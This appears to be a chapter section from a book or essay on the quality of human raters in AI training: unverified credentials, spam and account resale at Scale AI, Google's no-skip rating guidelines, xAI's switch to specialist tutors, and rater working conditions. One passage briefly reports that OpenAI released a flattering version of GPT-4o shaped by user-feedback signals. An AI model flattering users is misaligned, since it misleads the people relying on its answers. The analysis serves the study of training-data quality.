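### Degrees that nobody checked

For specialist work, companies depend on raters being who they say they are. In June 2025, Inc. magazine reported on "Bulba Experts", a program in which Scale AI recruited people to help train Google's AI. Landymore summarizes the findings in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*, for the technology site Futurism. The program was supposed to employ authorities in relevant fields, but internal documents covering March 2023 to April 2024 contain complaints about "spam", which included gibberish, incorrect information and reasoning written by GPT.

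A former contributor told Inc. that the work often required advanced degrees that many people didn't have. A former manager, who reviewed and approved contributions, said that clients required certain degrees but nobody verified them. The same manager recalled receiving 800 spammers at once, who spammed every task. Some people the company caught came back by disguising their location. Supervisors were advised to screen entries with ZeroGPT, a type of AI detector that the documents about OpenAI's contractors forbid. Various memos also called for excluding or removing contributors from whole countries, including Kenya and Pakistan, which would have removed honest experts along with the spammers.

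A Scale AI spokesperson disputed the story, saying that it was full of inaccuracies and that the documents showed clear safeguards for removing spam before anything reached customers. Both sides could be partly right, since a filter that catches gibberish may still pass a confident, well-written answer from someone without the degree. Such answers are more harmful than gibberish because, if too many claims of expertise are false, a company that gives extra weight to claimed experts can do worse than one that counts everyone equally.

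AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in European accounts for AI training platforms, including Scale AI's Outlier. A buyer could work under the seller's verified name and qualifications, so checking a diploma doesn't guarantee that its holder does the rating.

Stricter identity checks have also drawn objections. Popular AI (2026), in *The people training AI say they're being surveilled*, reports that the privacy group noyb filed five complaints in October 2026 about Outlier's tracking and biometric checks of European workers. Scale AI replied that it discloses its practices and that contributors agree to them. Regulators have not found any wrongdoing. A platform could reduce this conflict by replacing some of its monitoring with short tests that have known answers, which would catch an unqualified substitute without recording the worker's screen.

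Real experts can also go unused. In *The Meta-Scale AI Partnership*, Casilli, a sociologist who studies this labor, cites a year-long investigation by the news organization Africa Uncensored. It found that thousands of highly credentialed "AI tutors" around the world sat idle for months while others did the work for very low pay. Casilli's interpretation is that Scale AI hired the tutors to impress investors. The number of doctors a company has hired therefore doesn't show how many medical answers a doctor has read.

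### Rating answers outside one's knowledge

A company may also knowingly ask raters to evaluate responses outside their expertise. In December 2024, TechCrunch reported that Google had given new instructions to contractors at GlobalLogic, an outsourcing firm whose workers evaluate responses from Gemini models. Contractors could previously skip a prompt if they lacked critical expertise, for example in coding or mathematics. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* quotes the new guidelines: "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge." Contractors were instead to rate the parts they understood and add a note about what they did not know. According to Techzine's *Google’s Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses*, they could still skip a prompt only if material was missing, such as the response, or if it contained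 harmful content that required a special consent form. One contractor objected that the point of skipping had been to pass the prompt to someone who knew more.

Google told Engadget that raters give feedback on style and format as well as content, so the change would not necessarily affect Gemini's accuracy. That is reasonable if Google collects a separate score for each quality, as Coyne recommends. If a contractor with no medical training has to give a single overall rating, it may reflect her opinion of the layout rather than the accuracy of the medical content.

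Suppose one rater in five knows cardiology and picks the correct response 90% of the time. The other four always pick the better laid-out response, which in this case is wrong. If those four skip the question, the correct response wins 90% of comparisons, but if everyone answers, it wins 18%. Google could use the contractors' notes to undo this damage by discounting the ratings that came with a warning. Each such note is in effect a report that β is low for this pair, which most methods for weighting raters have to estimate. It is not publicly known whether Google used the notes this way.

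Google also said that the ratings do not directly affect its algorithms but, in aggregate, help it measure how well its systems work. It told the Guardian much the same in September 2025, adding that the ratings do not directly affect its models either, in a passage quoted in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (Casilli, 2025). GlobalLogic declined to comment that time. If the ratings never enter a reward model, these contractors cannot teach Gemini a mistake in the way the training experiments describe. But measurements can still influence which version a company releases. OpenAI's A/B tests, for example, did not train GPT-4o but were a large part of why OpenAI released the flattering version.

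### From generalists to specialists

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, made the most visible switch to expert raters. On September 12, 2025, it laid off at least 500 people from the team that labels and explains data for its chatbot, Grok, according to a Business Insider report relayed in Engadget's *xAI reportedly laid off at least 500 AI tutors working on Grok*. The team had about 1,500 members, and xAI's email told staff that it no longer needed most of its generalist tutors, as Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk’s Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees* (2025) reports. When Reuters asked for comment, the company pointed to a post in which it promised to expand its team of specialist tutors tenfold, in fields such as science, finance and medicine.

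The post said that specialists were "adding huge value" but gave no measurements. Outlook Business' *Elon Musk's xAI Lays Off at Least 500 Staff* reports that xAI gave its tutors subject tests around the time of the layoffs, so the company seems to have looked beyond credentials. A test of medical knowledge is better evidence of expertise than a credential on a résumé, but it doesn't measure how reliably someone judges answers, because a person can pass a medical exam and still prefer an answer because it is longer.

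The new tutors were to supply their own text, audio and video as well as ratings, so any improvement in Grok could come from better material to imitate rather than better judgments. Specialists also have no special authority on some of the questions the generalists used to answer, such as whether an explanation is clear to someone with no background in the subject, and may even be worse judges of them.

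In early 2026 xAI was recruiting accountants, scientists and, to improve Grok's humor, comedians. It employed them directly, while its rivals typically use contractors from outside firms. By June it had paused hiring of specialists, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Pauses Hiring for Specialists to Train Grok Chatbot* (2026), which cites people with knowledge of the matter. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Taps Starlink Staffer to Run Grok Training Team* (2026) reports that the team still included hundreds of experts a few days later, when a manager from SpaceX's Starlink division took it over. xAI might have paused hiring because the specialists had helped less than it hoped, because it had enough of them, or because it wanted to save money. Neither the expansion nor the pause is good evidence about the value of experts without a comparison of Grok trained on expert and non-expert feedback.

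### Time, training and distress

Raters need enough time to apply what they know. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a study by the Communications Workers of America union and the advocacy group TechEquity, combines a survey of 160 US data workers with 15 interviews. Many data workers have an estimated time for each task, and more than half of those workers felt that it was often too short to complete the task accurately. Of all respondents, 87% said they regularly received tasks for which they lacked adequate training. The respondents' median wage was $15 an hour, while some of the lawyers who train models earn $400 an hour.

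The survey comes from organizations that campaign for these workers, and people with grievances may have been more likely to answer it. It also covers many kinds of data work, not only comparisons of chatbot responses. But it gives some support to Wen and colleagues' defense of their setup, which was that real raters often can't check long documents either. It doesn't show that a three-minute limit per question is typical. A hurried rater will probably rely more on what she can see at a glance, such as length and formatting.

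A hypothesis put forward in July 2026 is that distress from long exposure to stressful or disturbing material shifts raters' preferences in a particular direction. Tiredness by itself might only make their choices more random, which lowers β and shrinks the reward gaps. If people working under similar conditions shifted the same way, adding more of them would not cancel the shift, and a reward model could learn it as if it were a fact about good answers. So far there is only an argument and a plan for testing it, and no study has shown that this happened in any released model. A company could test the hypothesis cheaply by giving raters the same pairs at the start of a week and again after several days of reviewing violent content, and comparing them with a second group that spent those days on harmless material.

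### From a bad rating to a changed model

None of these reports gives a rate of wrongdoing. A contractor told Cox that "tons" of people had been caught using AI, but the group numbered in the thousands, so the share caught could be 1% or 20%, and nobody has counted those who were not caught. In both articles, Cox invites people who review prompts to get in touch, which helps uncover wrongdoing but does not give a reliable estimate of how common it is. A company could estimate this by slipping pairs with known answers into the work of a random sample of raters. If 5% of 400 sampled raters did no better than chance over a long enough series, the true share would probably be within about 2 percentage points of 5%.

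The effect on models is even harder to establish, because companies filter and combine ratings before they use them. Scale AI says that it removed spam before delivery, but outsiders can't check how much got through. OpenAI itself links a change in GPT-4o's behavior to the thumbs signal, but it altered several things at once and offered only an early assessment of the cause. Isolating the signal's effect would require retraining the model without it and keeping everything else the same. If Scale AI's customers knew which contractors it had labeled "cheating", they could run a similar experiment by training one reward model with those contractors' ratings and another without them.
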